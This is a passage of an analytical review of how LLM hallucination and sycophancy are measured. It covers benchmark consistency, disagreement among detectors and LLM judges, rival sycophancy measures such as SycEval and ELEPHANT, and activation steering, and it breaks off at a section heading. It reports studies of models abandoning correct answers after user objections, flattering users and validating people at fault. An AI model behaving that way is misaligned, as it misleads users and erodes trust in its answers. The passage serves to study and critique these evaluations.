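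Their clearest case is Med-HALT, a medical benchmark. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, scored about 29% on it with little variation between prompts, but changed its answer on 52% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, its accuracy was about 20%, and it changed its answer on only 23% of the questions. Two papers could report similar error rates on these benchmarks, one for a model that repeats the same falsehoods and the other for a model that guesses.

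The distinction between guesses and misconceptions affects what developers should do. A model that guesses can give inconsistent answers, which a measure of its uncertainty may catch. A model that repeats a misconception with high confidence will pass that check, so its developer needs outside fact-checking or better training data. Ganesh and colleagues found that existing methods for detecting hallucinations mostly detect inconsistency, not error. The distinction also complicates AA-Omniscience's third rate, which treats every wrong answer as a case where the model should have declined to answer, even though a model may show no sign of uncertainty when it repeats a misconception.

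A question counts towards the 52% if any two prompts produce different answers, so adding prompts can raise the figure but never lower it. For individual questions, Ganesh and colleagues use a steadier measure, the probability that two randomly chosen prompts produce the same answer, and call a question consistent if this is at least 0.8. If a model switches between only two answers, it has to give one of them at least about 89% of the time to qualify. The format may also exaggerate guessing, because the researchers recorded the option to which each model assigned the highest probability, so the models could not answer "I don't know".

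Even so, the result weakens the second explanation for TruthfulQA's weak correlation, that its questions leaked and its answer key has errors. Those flaws could lower a correlation, but they wouldn't obviously make a model's wrong answers so much more consistent on TruthfulQA than on Med-HALT. A real difference between misconceptions and gaps in knowledge would explain both the weak correlation and the difference in consistency.

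### One definition, or no umbrella term?

Liu and colleagues argue for a shared definition of hallucination. If every study specified its reference world and conflict policy, readers could see whether two results were comparable. Their example is the claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%", which means little until someone specifies which hallucinations. A shared definition would also help researchers build artificial environments, such as games and simulated databases, in which the truth of every claim is known and nobody has to label answers by hand.

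The proposal's weakness is that it gives different failures one definition without showing that they are related. An invented quotation, a misread table and an outdated fact all fit the definition, as does almost any other false statement if a team chooses a suitable reference world. Liu and colleagues suggest a common cause when they describe hallucination as inaccurate internal world modeling, but their formal definition refers only to claims in the output. An answer therefore counts as a hallucination even if the model represents the fact correctly and states the opposite to please a user.

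For factual questions, Ganesh and colleagues replace "hallucination" and "factuality" with three categories: consistently correct answers, consistent errors, and randomness, which includes correct answers that a different prompt would have changed. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, models are 25–30% accurate but consistently correct on only 15–20% of questions, a gap the old terms would hide. The new categories can also be used without claiming what a model "knows", which is hard to establish.

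However, their scheme covers only multiple-choice questions about the world. It leaves out unfaithful summaries, which were among the first failures called hallucinations. A hospital choosing a system to summarize patient records would still need a word for statements that the records don't support. The scheme also depends on a threshold, since a question that counts as consistent at 0.8 may count as random at 0.9.

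The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because they solve different problems. The reference world and conflict policy explain why two teams would mark the same answer differently. The consistency categories distinguish wrong answers that any factual test would mark the same way. "Hallucination" can remain the name of a research field, much as "infection" covers diseases with different causes and treatments.

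## Do hallucination detectors agree about the same answers?

Researchers can isolate the effect of scoring on a hallucination rate by running several scorers on one fixed set of answers.

### How the scorers work

Most scorers compare a model's answer with a reference text. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which city the River Yarra flows through. The reference answer is "Melbourne". The model's 19-word reply names Melbourne and correctly adds that it is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria.

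ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Here that series is one word, which makes up 1/19 of the reply and all of the reference. The score is the harmonic mean of those two shares, 0.10. Published studies have counted anything below 0.3 or 0.5 as a hallucination, so this correct reply would be counted as one. If the reference is "Greek and Roman statues were painted in vibrant hues", a false answer that inserts "not" before "painted" scores 0.95 and passes.

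Embedding metrics such as BERTScore use a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. They then match each word with the closest one in the other text. "Bright" and "vibrant" therefore score as similar, but two sentences that differ only in a date can also score as very similar.

An entailment classifier tests whether one text follows from another. The word "Melbourne" alone doesn't imply anything about Victoria, so a strict classifier would reject the reply. A question-and-answer check such as Q² turns the reply into questions ("Which state is Melbourne the capital of?"), looks for the answers in the source text and compares them with the reply. An LLM judge's verdict depends on whether its written instructions allow true additions.

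### Six types of metric on the same answers

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six types of metric on four datasets. They covered 37 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and five decoding methods (ways of choosing each next word from a model's probabilities). Only two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, included responses already labeled for hallucination. Those responses came from older systems such as GPT-2 and ChatGPT, so the figures for agreement with human labels don't describe the 37 models.

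Most of the metrics correlated weakly with each other. On Begin, a set of conversations based on a supplied text, a trained evaluator of factual consistency had a moderate negative correlation with the LLM judge.

The judge matched the labels best on average, with a weighted F1 of 0.74. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated) with recall (the share of hallucinated responses that the scorer flags). Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels according to how common each label is. Random guessing would score between 0.50 and 0.56. The consistency evaluator averaged 0.50 on PRAUC, which summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds. Kulkarni and colleagues treat that score as no better than chance. PRAUC and weighted F1 are on different scales, but the evaluator's weighted F1 was also low, at 0.54.

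Detectors that did well on one dataset often didn't do well on another. Critic, an entailment classifier trained on dialogue, scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on the three parts of Begin but only 0.49 on HaluEval's dialogues. The choice of metric could also reverse a conclusion about a model. Google's early Gemma models often declined to answer, so they scored poorly on similarity to the source text but well with Critic and the judge.

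Even the best scorer had a questionable rule. It sorted responses into five categories and counted a response as a hallucination if it disagreed with the reference, or if it agreed fully but contained more, so the reply about Melbourne would count as one.

### When most answers are hallucinated

A scorer that labels everything a hallucination will look accurate if most answers are hallucinated. This happened on one part of Begin, where human annotators had labelled about 83% of 2,950 responses as hallucinated. The consistency evaluator flagged all but one of the 2,950, so it was right about 83% of the time. The LLM judge had about the same accuracy.

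Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The expected agreement is how often two scorers would match if each kept its own rate of flagging but chose which responses to flag at random. The annotators flagged 83% of the responses and the judge flagged 73%. By chance, both would flag 0.83 × 0.73 ≈ 61% of the responses and both would clear 0.17 × 0.27 ≈ 5%, for a total of about 65% before rounding. The table uses counts reconstructed from the published scores to compare the judge with a scorer that flags everything.

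| | LLM judge | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated responses flagged (of about 2,450) | About 2,050 | 2,450 |
| Faithful responses cleared (of about 500) | About 395 | 0 |
| Observed agreement with annotators | 83% | 83% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 65% | 83% |
| Kappa | 0.51 | 0 |

The two scorers also agree with each other on 73% of the responses, but only because one flags every response and the other, the judge, flags 73% of them, so kappa is again 0. Kulkarni and colleagues call this kind of overlap a "mirage". They blame the evaluator's tendency to flag everything, but their own method may have contributed. They set each metric's threshold to maximize weighted F1, and flagging everything in this dataset scores 0.75.

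*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that kappa can fall towards zero when one label is rare, even if the scorer is good. If only 5% of responses were hallucinated and the judge's error rates stayed the same, its kappa would drop from 0.51 to about 0.22. The paper recommends balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinations flagged and the share of faithful responses cleared. The judge gets 0.81 however common hallucinations are, and the scorer that flags everything gets 0.50.

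A scorer's errors also distort comparisons between models. If the scorer makes errors at the same rates on both models, the measured difference between their hallucination rates equals the true difference multiplied by (the scorer's true-positive rate − its false-positive rate). For this judge, that factor is about 0.84 − 0.21 = 0.63, so a true gap of 10 percentage points would be measured as about 6.

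### A test with newer judges

The models that Kulkarni and colleagues tested are now old, and so is the judge they used. They call it GPT-4, but it was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Newer judges can agree closely on simple material. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the same label to 97.7% of sampled answers to short factual questions, though all three could still share an error.

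Valjakka and colleagues tested for such errors with 300 questions, drawn about equally from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Three small open models each answered every question, giving 900 answers. One annotator labelled all of them. A second independently labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 90.3%, a kappa of 0.81.

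The annotators judged factual correctness. They flagged an answer if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false detail, but they allowed true details that were not in the reference. The first annotator labeled 401 answers as hallucinated and 499 as not hallucinated.

The automated scorers were word-overlap and embedding metrics, an entailment classifier and seven LLM judges. Each judge worked with more than one set of instructions. Under the faithfulness instructions, it had to flag any claim that the reference didn't support. Under the factual instructions, it had to flag contradictions and false details, with the explanation that information missing from the reference isn't necessarily wrong. The table shows the hallucination rate that each scorer would report for each model, calculated by adding up the published error counts.

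| Scorer | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | – | – | 38% | 45% | 51% |
| Entailment classifier, strict | 468 | 6 | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 381 | 4 | 79% | 81% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4, factual | 76 | 47 | 38% | 47% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 84 | 43 | 45% | 48% | 54% |
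| Claude Opus 4.7, factual | 54 | 58 | 36% | 44% | 52% |
| BERTScore | 146 | 123 | 50% | 44% | 47% |
| ROUGE-L | 63 | 195 | 31% | 30% | 28% |

Mistral's hallucination rate on the same 300 answers ranges from 28% to 99%, depending on the detection method. The entailment classifier ranks the models in the same order as the annotator but shrinks the 13-point gap between Gemma and Mistral to one point. ROUGE-L reverses the order. The thresholds, which the researchers set separately for each model, may explain part of that reversal.

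### Why the errors go in one direction

With faithfulness instructions, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 answers and missed only four hallucinations. This imbalance is expected, because a correct reference doesn't support any claim that is false or contradicts it. A perfect faithfulness scorer would therefore flag everything that a perfect factual scorer flags, plus every answer that adds a true claim the reference doesn't support.

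The factual instructions were also longer and more structured, which might itself have helped the judge. To check this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured version of each set and ran all four with GPT-5-mini. With the factual instructions, kappa was 0.71 for the short version and 0.74 for the structured one. With the faithfulness instructions, it was 0.41 and 0.31. The improvement therefore came from the factual standard, not the extra structure.

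In another experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shortened 140 answers that both annotators had judged free of hallucination. It cut each one down to the words that answered the question, and could delete words but not add or rewrite any. Human auditors, who didn't see the judge's labels, rejected two of the shortened answers. The average length of the other 138 fell from 48 words to 16.

GPT-5-mini then scored both versions with the faithfulness instructions. It flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). With the additions removed, the judge cleared 45 answers it had flagged before and flagged only four it had cleared. Random error would have produced similar numbers of changes in both directions. The researchers chose the answers by their human labels, not by the judge's earlier mistakes, so there was no reason to expect a second run alone to lower the rate.

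The shortened answers differed from the originals in length as well as content. With the factual instructions, all seven judges disagreed with the annotator more often on longer answers, so length could account for some of the drop. But length is unlikely to explain most of it, because changing the instructions had a similar effect without altering the answers. The remaining 32 false positives must have other causes. Every answer in this experiment was correct, so the experiment can't show whether shortening answers would also make the judge miss more errors.

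### Noise, bias or a different target

Scorers can disagree because of random noise, because one of them has a systematic bias, or because they measure different things. Researchers need different evidence for each.

If noise causes the disagreement, a judge will also change some of its labels when it scores the same answers again. Its errors won't consistently favor one label, and a majority vote over several runs will reduce them. Valjakka and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini twice with the same faithfulness instructions, and it wrongly flagged 255 correct answers the first time and 266 the second. With factual instructions it wrongly flagged 58, a far bigger change than the rerun produced.

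The human labels may be wrong too. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined summaries on which GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the dataset's label. Human adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from another. But the adjudicators saw the models' explanations before deciding, which may have swayed them.

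A biased judge can be perfectly consistent, so rerunning it won't reveal the bias. Researchers have to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested judges that chose the better of two replies by showing them each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had test-retest reliabilities of at least 0.95, yet their choices between the first and second positions were 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from an even split. Position can't affect a judge that scores one answer at a time, but researchers could test such a judge by varying an answer's tone or formatting.

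One-sided errors don't show whether a judge is biased or is measuring something different from the human labels. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of a set of TruthfulQA answers. It rejected 8.5% of the correct answers but accepted only 0.46% of the incorrect ones. The correct answers it rejected were typically hedged or incomplete, so it might be biased against cautious wording, or it might be applying a stricter standard for what counts as a full answer.

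Researchers can show that the targets differ by changing only the standard and keeping the answers and the judge the same. The labels should then change mainly where the two standards conflict, as they did for true additions. A change of standard can also alter results based on human labels. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had annotators label unsupported but acceptable additions to summaries as "benign" and borderline cases as "questionable". When only unwanted hallucinations counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 49% and ranked fourth of ten models. When all three categories counted, its rate was 84% and it tied for seventh. Both rankings used the same annotations, so neither noise nor bias can explain the change. The rates aren't typical, because the researchers selected summaries on which automatic detectors had disagreed.

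Valjakka and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether people who apply the scorer's standard agree with its labels. The result would affect how to interpret their two strongest judges. With the same faithfulness instructions, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 factually correct answers and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84. Claude is clearly the better judge of facts under those instructions. But if most of the 381 answers contain claims that the reference doesn't support, GPT-5.4 followed the instructions more closely. Only human labels for faithfulness could show whether it did.

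## Is sycophancy one behaviour or several?

To call a reply sycophantic, researchers need some idea of what the model should have told this user, or what it would have told a different one. Studies have chosen this comparison in at least four ways, and the same reply can count as sycophantic under one but not another.

### Four measures and their baselines

| Measure | What the user might write | What counts as sycophancy | Baseline |
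|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | "I don't think that's right", after the model has answered | Changing the answer | The model's first answer |
| Stated opinion | "I'm a lifelong conservative. Should the government be (A) bigger or (B) smaller?" | Choosing the option that fits the user's views | An even split between agreeing and disagreeing |
| Self-image | "Am I wrong to pretend to my girlfriend that I'm broke?" | Comforting, hedging or accepting the user's premise | Human replies to the same post |
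| Bayesian | "I'm fairly sure he lied to her. Did he?" | Moving further towards the user's view than the evidence warrants | An ideal reasoner who sees the same evidence |

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenged their answers with rebuttals ranging from a simple contradiction to an invented citation. An LLM judge graded the answers before and after the rebuttals. The study counted a change from right to wrong as "regressive" sycophancy and a change from wrong to right as "progressive" sycophancy, and its overall sycophancy rate includes both.

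The best-known opinion test comes from Ethan Perez and colleagues. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The user gives a short biography and some core beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of replies that match the user's beliefs. If users hold each position equally often, a model that ignores what they say about themselves will score about 50%.

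*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's "face" too much. "Face" is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others. An LLM judge decides whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids clear guidance, or accepts the user's framing of the situation. The score for each behaviour is the model's rate minus the rate in human replies to the same prompts. On 3,027 requests for advice, models validated the user 72% of the time and people 22%, for an average score of 50 points.

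A fourth ELEPHANT score uses 1,591 pairs of posts in the style of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One post in each pair comes from someone the forum judged not at fault, and the other retells the story from the opponent's side. In 48% of pairs, models told both parties they had done nothing wrong.

Katherine Atwell and colleagues proposed the Bayesian measure in *BASIL* (2025). Suppose a model is 60% confident in an answer, and users object to 20% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. The odds that the answer is right start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. A user's objection multiplies them by 0.2/0.8, which gives 0.375, or a probability of about 27%, so an ideal reasoner would drop the answer. If the model dropped it and it was correct, SycEval would record regressive sycophancy, but the Bayesian measure would not count this as sycophancy unless the model's confidence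 fell below 27%. A model that started at 95% should still be about 83% confident after the same objection, so it should keep its answer.

Researchers can use this measure where no answer key exists, but someone has to supply the 20% and the 80%. Ye and colleagues point out that the framework raises the question of what determines a rational baseline.

Even a single paper can combine different measures. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tests whether models accept false medical claims. In some trials the claim comes with the question, and any wrong reply that matches it counts as sycophantic. In others the claim comes only after the model has answered correctly. A model that already believed the false claim would count as sycophantic in the first kind of trial but would be excluded from the second.

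### What the literature measures

*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five approaches to measuring sycophancy. Researchers give the user a persona, ask "Are you sure?", plant misleading keywords in a query, pair an image with a false description, or have a language model do the evaluation. The last approach scores replies while the other four provoke them, so a study can easily fall into two categories.

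Batzner and colleagues' main criticism is that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. The one study with human raters had them judge overall performance. Batzner and colleagues recommend that researchers who haven't tested human perception use a term such as "agreeableness bias" instead of "sycophancy". That seems too strict for the rebuttal test, since a model that abandons a correct answer causes the same harm whether or not the user notices any flattery. The recommendation is more reasonable for claims about praise and tone, because people have to judge what counts as "excessive".

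Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and classified the behaviours by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so explicitly or implicitly. The table gives the number of papers covering each combination.

| | Verifiable position | Subjective position | Personal traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

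The reversal test belongs in the first cell of the top row, and the praise test under explicit responses to traits. Many papers cover more than one cell, so the counts add up to 130, of which 101 concern positions. An article that cites "the sycophancy literature" as evidence that chatbots flatter people therefore relies mostly on studies of positions rather than flattery.

### Do experts agree on what counts?

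Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 47 of whom had written papers in the review. Of all the experts surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. The experts also rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Changing from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback had the highest average rating. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, and deferential language averaged close to zero.

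The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, but the reliability of the average across all the experts was 0.960. The second figure follows from the first and the number of raters, by a standard formula for averages:

reliability of the average = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With k = 106 experts and a single-expert reliability of r = 0.184, the reliability of the average rating is 19.50/20.32, or 0.960. With ten experts, it would be 0.69. Even if a single expert's reliability were only 0.05, the average of 106 would reach 0.85. The high figure means that another large panel would probably put the behaviours in much the same order, but any two experts may still use different definitions.

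Ye and colleagues interpret the low figure as evidence that experts disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Some of the variation may instead come from some experts simply giving higher ratings than others, which also lowers this kind of reliability.

The way the team prepared the data may have further lowered the agreement figure of 0.184. The team reversed the ratings of behaviours it regarded as non-sycophantic, such as correcting a user's error, and reports using the reversed data in all analyses. If an expert rates unwarranted praise +2 and correcting an error −2, the reversal gives both +2 and removes the sharp distinction the expert made. The figure may therefore understate how well experts agree on which behaviours are sycophantic.

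The experts also seemed to treat positions and persons differently. They rated implicit and explicit agreement with a user's position similarly (1.20 and 1.13), but for behaviour directed at the person, explicit forms averaged 1.15 and implicit ones only 0.14. Some categories contain very few behaviours, though. Unwarranted praise, for example, is the only item for explicit responses to traits, so other examples might have produced a different pattern.

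### Is Gemini the most sycophantic model or the least?

Ye and colleagues point to a conflict in rankings, with Gemini the most sycophantic model in SycEval and the least in ELEPHANT. Cheng and colleagues make the same comparison. The headline results do show this, but SycEval tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and ELEPHANT tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model. SycEval also compared only three models, and their overall rates differed by less than six points, from 56.71% for ChatGPT to 62.47% for Gemini.

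Gemini's low ranking on ELEPHANT is better supported. It had the lowest score, or tied for it, on 7 of the 11 measures. In posts where the forum had blamed the writer, Gemini accepted the writer's framing less often than people did, while every other model did so more often. But on validation in ordinary requests for advice, it had only the sixth-lowest score of the 11 models.

The larger problem is that about three quarters of SycEval's overall sycophancy rate (43.52 of 58.19 percentage points) consists of cases where a model changed a wrong answer to a right one, which SycEval calls progressive sycophancy. Ye and colleagues' survey classifies this behaviour as non-sycophantic, although it describes progressive sycophancy as agreeing with incorrect rebuttals. Counting these cases is defensible, because a model that changes its answer whenever someone objects is deferring to the user even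 when the new answer is correct. But a model that rechecks its work and finds a mistake will get the same score.

Excluding these corrections changes the order of the models. Fanous and colleagues report right-to-wrong changes in 9.25% of cases for Gemini, 14.40% for ChatGPT and 18.31% for Claude. Gemini then has the lowest rate in SycEval as well, so the benchmarks no longer appear to contradict each other.

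This still doesn't show that Gemini was the least likely to abandon a correct answer. The progressive and regressive rates add up to the overall rate, so both must be shares of all cases, and a model that starts with fewer correct answers has fewer to abandon. Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and abandons 10 of those answers, while another answers 80 correctly and abandons 16. The first has the lower regressive rate, 10% against 16%, but it abandons 25% of its correct answers, while the second abandons 20%.

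The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of model. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) repeated SycEval's strongest rebuttal on 400 questions with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. GPT-4o, the judge in the original study, classified 93 exchanges as sycophantic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash classified only 40 that way when judging the same answers. Both judges classified the same 29 exchanges as sycophantic, and the kappa for their agreement was about 0.34.

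Pulipaka and colleagues read the 20 exchanges, out of the 40, that their own judge had cleared. In 9, the model had properly corrected a mistake. In the other 11, it had kept a correct answer, but the Gemini judge had marked it wrong because of its wording or format. They describe the remaining 20 as real reversals of correct answers, but that contradicts their own counts. Gemini recorded only 19 right-to-wrong changes, and the 11 grading errors must be among them, so at most 8 of the 400 exchanges can be reversals of the kind most people would call sycophantic.

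### Telling warmth from deference

A kind reply can also be honest, which is a difficulty for ELEPHANT. Pulipaka and colleagues ran ELEPHANT's judges on 50 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair opened with the same sympathetic sentence and gave the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion that the facts supported, while the other sided with the user regardless of the facts. The validation judge flagged all the sound replies and 96% of the others.

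The framing judge was much better at telling the paired replies apart, flagging 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the others. But when the researchers varied the style of the sound replies, it flagged 70% to 96% of them, depending on the style. In a third experiment, they instructed a model to write cold, blunt replies to 200 prompts. These scored very well on ELEPHANT, yet Pulipaka and colleagues' judge flagged 56.5% of them for failing to respond properly to what the user had shared. One model wrote all of these replies on instruction, so the experiments show what ELEPHANT's judges react to, not how often they misjudge ordinary replies.

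Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that validation is sometimes appropriate, which is one reason they subtract the human rate from the models' rate. This correction depends on which humans they use, since strangers who answer questions online may be blunter than friends. If friends validated the user in 60% of the same cases, the models' average score would be 12 points instead of 50.

Their paired posts are less prone to this problem, because a model can be kind to both parties without clearing both of blame. However, GPT-4o wrote the wrongdoers' versions and may have made the wrongdoers sound more reasonable than they were. A model could then clear both parties based on the evidence it had.

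### How much is ordinary instability?

A model may also change its answer for reasons unrelated to pleasing the user, such as a small change in the prompt's wording or format. Batzner and colleagues note that "Are you sure?" tests don't distinguish sycophancy from this sensitivity to the prompt. The reversal team could check by sending a neutral follow-up, such as "Please answer the question again". If the model abandoned 30% of its correct answers after an objection and 12% after the neutral message, the objection would account for at most about 18 percentage points.

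The blog post *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy* (andrejfsantos, 2025) tried something similar with hints. Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered 75% of a set of science questions correctly, but only 41% when the user suggested a wrong option. Many studies would report the whole 34-point drop as sycophancy.

He then added text that expressed no opinion about the answer. The unfinished sentence "I think the answer is" lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Irrelevant sentences that happened to contain the label of a wrong option, such as one about a shop called "Answer A", lowered it by about 19 points. Similar sentences without a matching label lowered it by 7, so repeating the label accounted for about 12 of those points. Subtracting the 1 and the 12 from the original drop leaves about 22 points that may be sycophancy.

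The subtraction assumes that these effects add up, and the experiment covers only one model, which is now old. It still shows that a test without controls can overstate the effect by half. Instability is unlikely to be the whole explanation in general. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models endorsed a counterargument more readily when a user raised it as a follow-up than when the models saw both arguments together. Random wavering would not obviously favour the user's side.

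### One family or separate behaviours?

Cheng and colleagues' theory treats all of these behaviours as one family. Agreeing with users and praising them supports their self-image, while hedging and leaving errors uncorrected avoids threatening it. One of their experiments gives the theory some support. They trained Llama-3-8B to prefer less validating replies. Its validation score on requests for advice fell from 0.59 to −0.12, and its indirectness score fell from 0.73 to 0.36, although the training hadn't targeted indirectness. Framing hardly changed, and training against framing directly had little effect on any of the three. The training examples may explain the link between validation and indirectness, since a reply that omits the comfort is often more direct.

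Comparisons across models give the theory less support. In ELEPHANT's published scores for 11 models, validation on requests for advice has a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with validation on posts from blamed writers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was the least validating model on the first set and the second most validating on the second. Within the posts from blamed writers, validation and indirectness correlate at about 0.8. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, two traits correlated more strongly within one set of prompts than a single trait did across two sets. Eleven models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but these results provide no evidence that validation is a stable trait of a model, let alone that sycophancy is.

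*Syco-bench* has four tests: whether a model sides with the user against a friend, shifts towards the user's position, rates an idea higher when the user claims it, and plays along with delusional statements. The four scores are generally only weakly related. *Syco-bench* suggests that each test may capture a fairly independent aspect of sycophancy, or that some of the tests may not fit the concept well. Noise is a third possibility. If two tests each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 between them would appear as 0.3.

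The strongest claim for a common core comes from people's ratings. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 participants across three studies read conversations and rated the chatbot, which addresses Batzner and colleagues' complaint that human judgement was missing. The scale's final eight items formed three factors: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. A single-factor model fitted significantly worse. But the factors were correlated, and a general factor accounted for about 70% of the variance in total scores in the second study and 61% in the third.

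The design of the conversations probably inflated that general factor. In those two studies, half of the chatbots had instructions to agree and flatter, and the other half to challenge the user. Agreement and obsequiousness would therefore rise together even if they were otherwise unrelated. In the second study, the published differences between the two groups imply a correlation of about 0.50 from the instructions alone, compared with 0.61 in the data. Among chatbots with the same instructions, the correlation would be only about 0.2, and the same calculation for the third study gives about 0.3. Some of the remaining correlation may be a halo effect, since the same person rated both qualities.

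Participants also trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more, while uncritical agreement made almost no difference. A total score across the three factors would hide this, and LLM judges may hide it too. People rated the flattering chatbots only 0.4 points more excited than the challenging ones on a five-point scale, but three LLM judges put the difference at about two points. Researchers who used only those judges would find the factors much harder to tell apart.

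Yang and colleagues made the most direct comparison by running SycEval, the Perez test and ELEPHANT on the same models. They used three small open model families whose developers had released versions from successive stages of training. The table compares each base model, which has learned only to continue text, with its instruction-tuned version, which developers have also trained on examples of good replies. The SycEval column counts only changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

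| Model family | SycEval | Perez | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% → 53.4% | 71.4% → 91.8% | 41.2% → 76.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% → 60.5% | 71.6% → 79.6% | 52.9% → 83.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% → 50.9% | 72.1% → 84.8% | 47.5% → 74.5% |

In all three families, the models became less likely to abandon correct answers and more likely to agree with the user's opinions and protect their self-image. If all three scores measured one tendency, they should have moved in the same direction.

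Instability partly explains this. Base models are poor at holding a conversation, so many of their reversals may have had little to do with the user. The pattern is also less uniform than it appears in the table. SmolLM3's SycEval rate had dropped to 24.5% at an intermediate stage before instruction tuning more than doubled it. From instruction tuning to the final version, all three scores rose in OLMo 3 and fell in SmolLM3, though one of SmolLM3's fell by only 0.1 points. Tülu 3 was the only model whose scores still clearly moved in opposite directions.

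A shared cause could also produce different scores. In the expert survey, 88.7% agreed that training on human preferences is the main cause of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that the preferred replies in such training data were slightly more validating and slightly less direct than the rejected ones. But in Yang and colleagues' models, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. These models are small, and some of their instruction data came from larger models already trained on preferences, so the result doesn't rule out preference training as the main cause in leading chatbots.

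The evidence so far fits separate behaviours better than a single one. Giving way on facts and comforting the user differ most clearly, and steering experiments, which change a model's internal activity directly, suggest that agreement and praise can also be separated. The same reward for pleasing users may still have produced both giving way and comforting. Developers may have since trained models to resist factual objections without changing their warmth, which would make scores for the two behaviours diverge. A paper that finds models abandoning their answers and a paper that finds them comforting users too much therefore don't replicate each other, even if the same training produced both results.

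## Can evidence from inside the model show that two behaviours are one failure?

Researchers can't tell from scores alone whether two behaviours share a cause, because one cause can produce different scores and separate causes can produce matching ones. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can look for causes more directly. They record the model's calculations during each behaviour, then alter those calculations and see which behaviours change.

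### Activations, directions and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. If the list had only two numbers, each activation would be a point on graph paper, and a direction would be an arrow on that paper. Suppose a team averages a model's activations at one layer for four groups of replies:

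| Replies | Average activation |
|---|---|
| The model gives way to the user | (4, 1) |
| The model keeps its answer | (1, 1) |
| The reply praises the user | (2, 5) |
| The reply contains no praise | (2, 1) |

The difference-in-means vector for a behaviour is the average with the behaviour minus the average without it. Here it is (3, 0) for giving way and (0, 4) for praise. To steer the model, the team adds a multiple of a vector to the activation while the model is writing:

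new activation = old activation + α × vector

With α = 1, the giving-way vector moves a reply from (1, 1) to (4, 1), the typical point for giving way. The second number, which represents praise, stays the same. If the praise vector had been (3, 4), steering towards praise would also have raised the first number by 3, and the model would probably have given way more often.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For (3, 0) and (3, 4), it is 9/(3 × 5) = 0.6. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost always close to right angles. A low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that two behaviours have separate mechanisms until steering confirms that they do.

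### Separating agreement from praise

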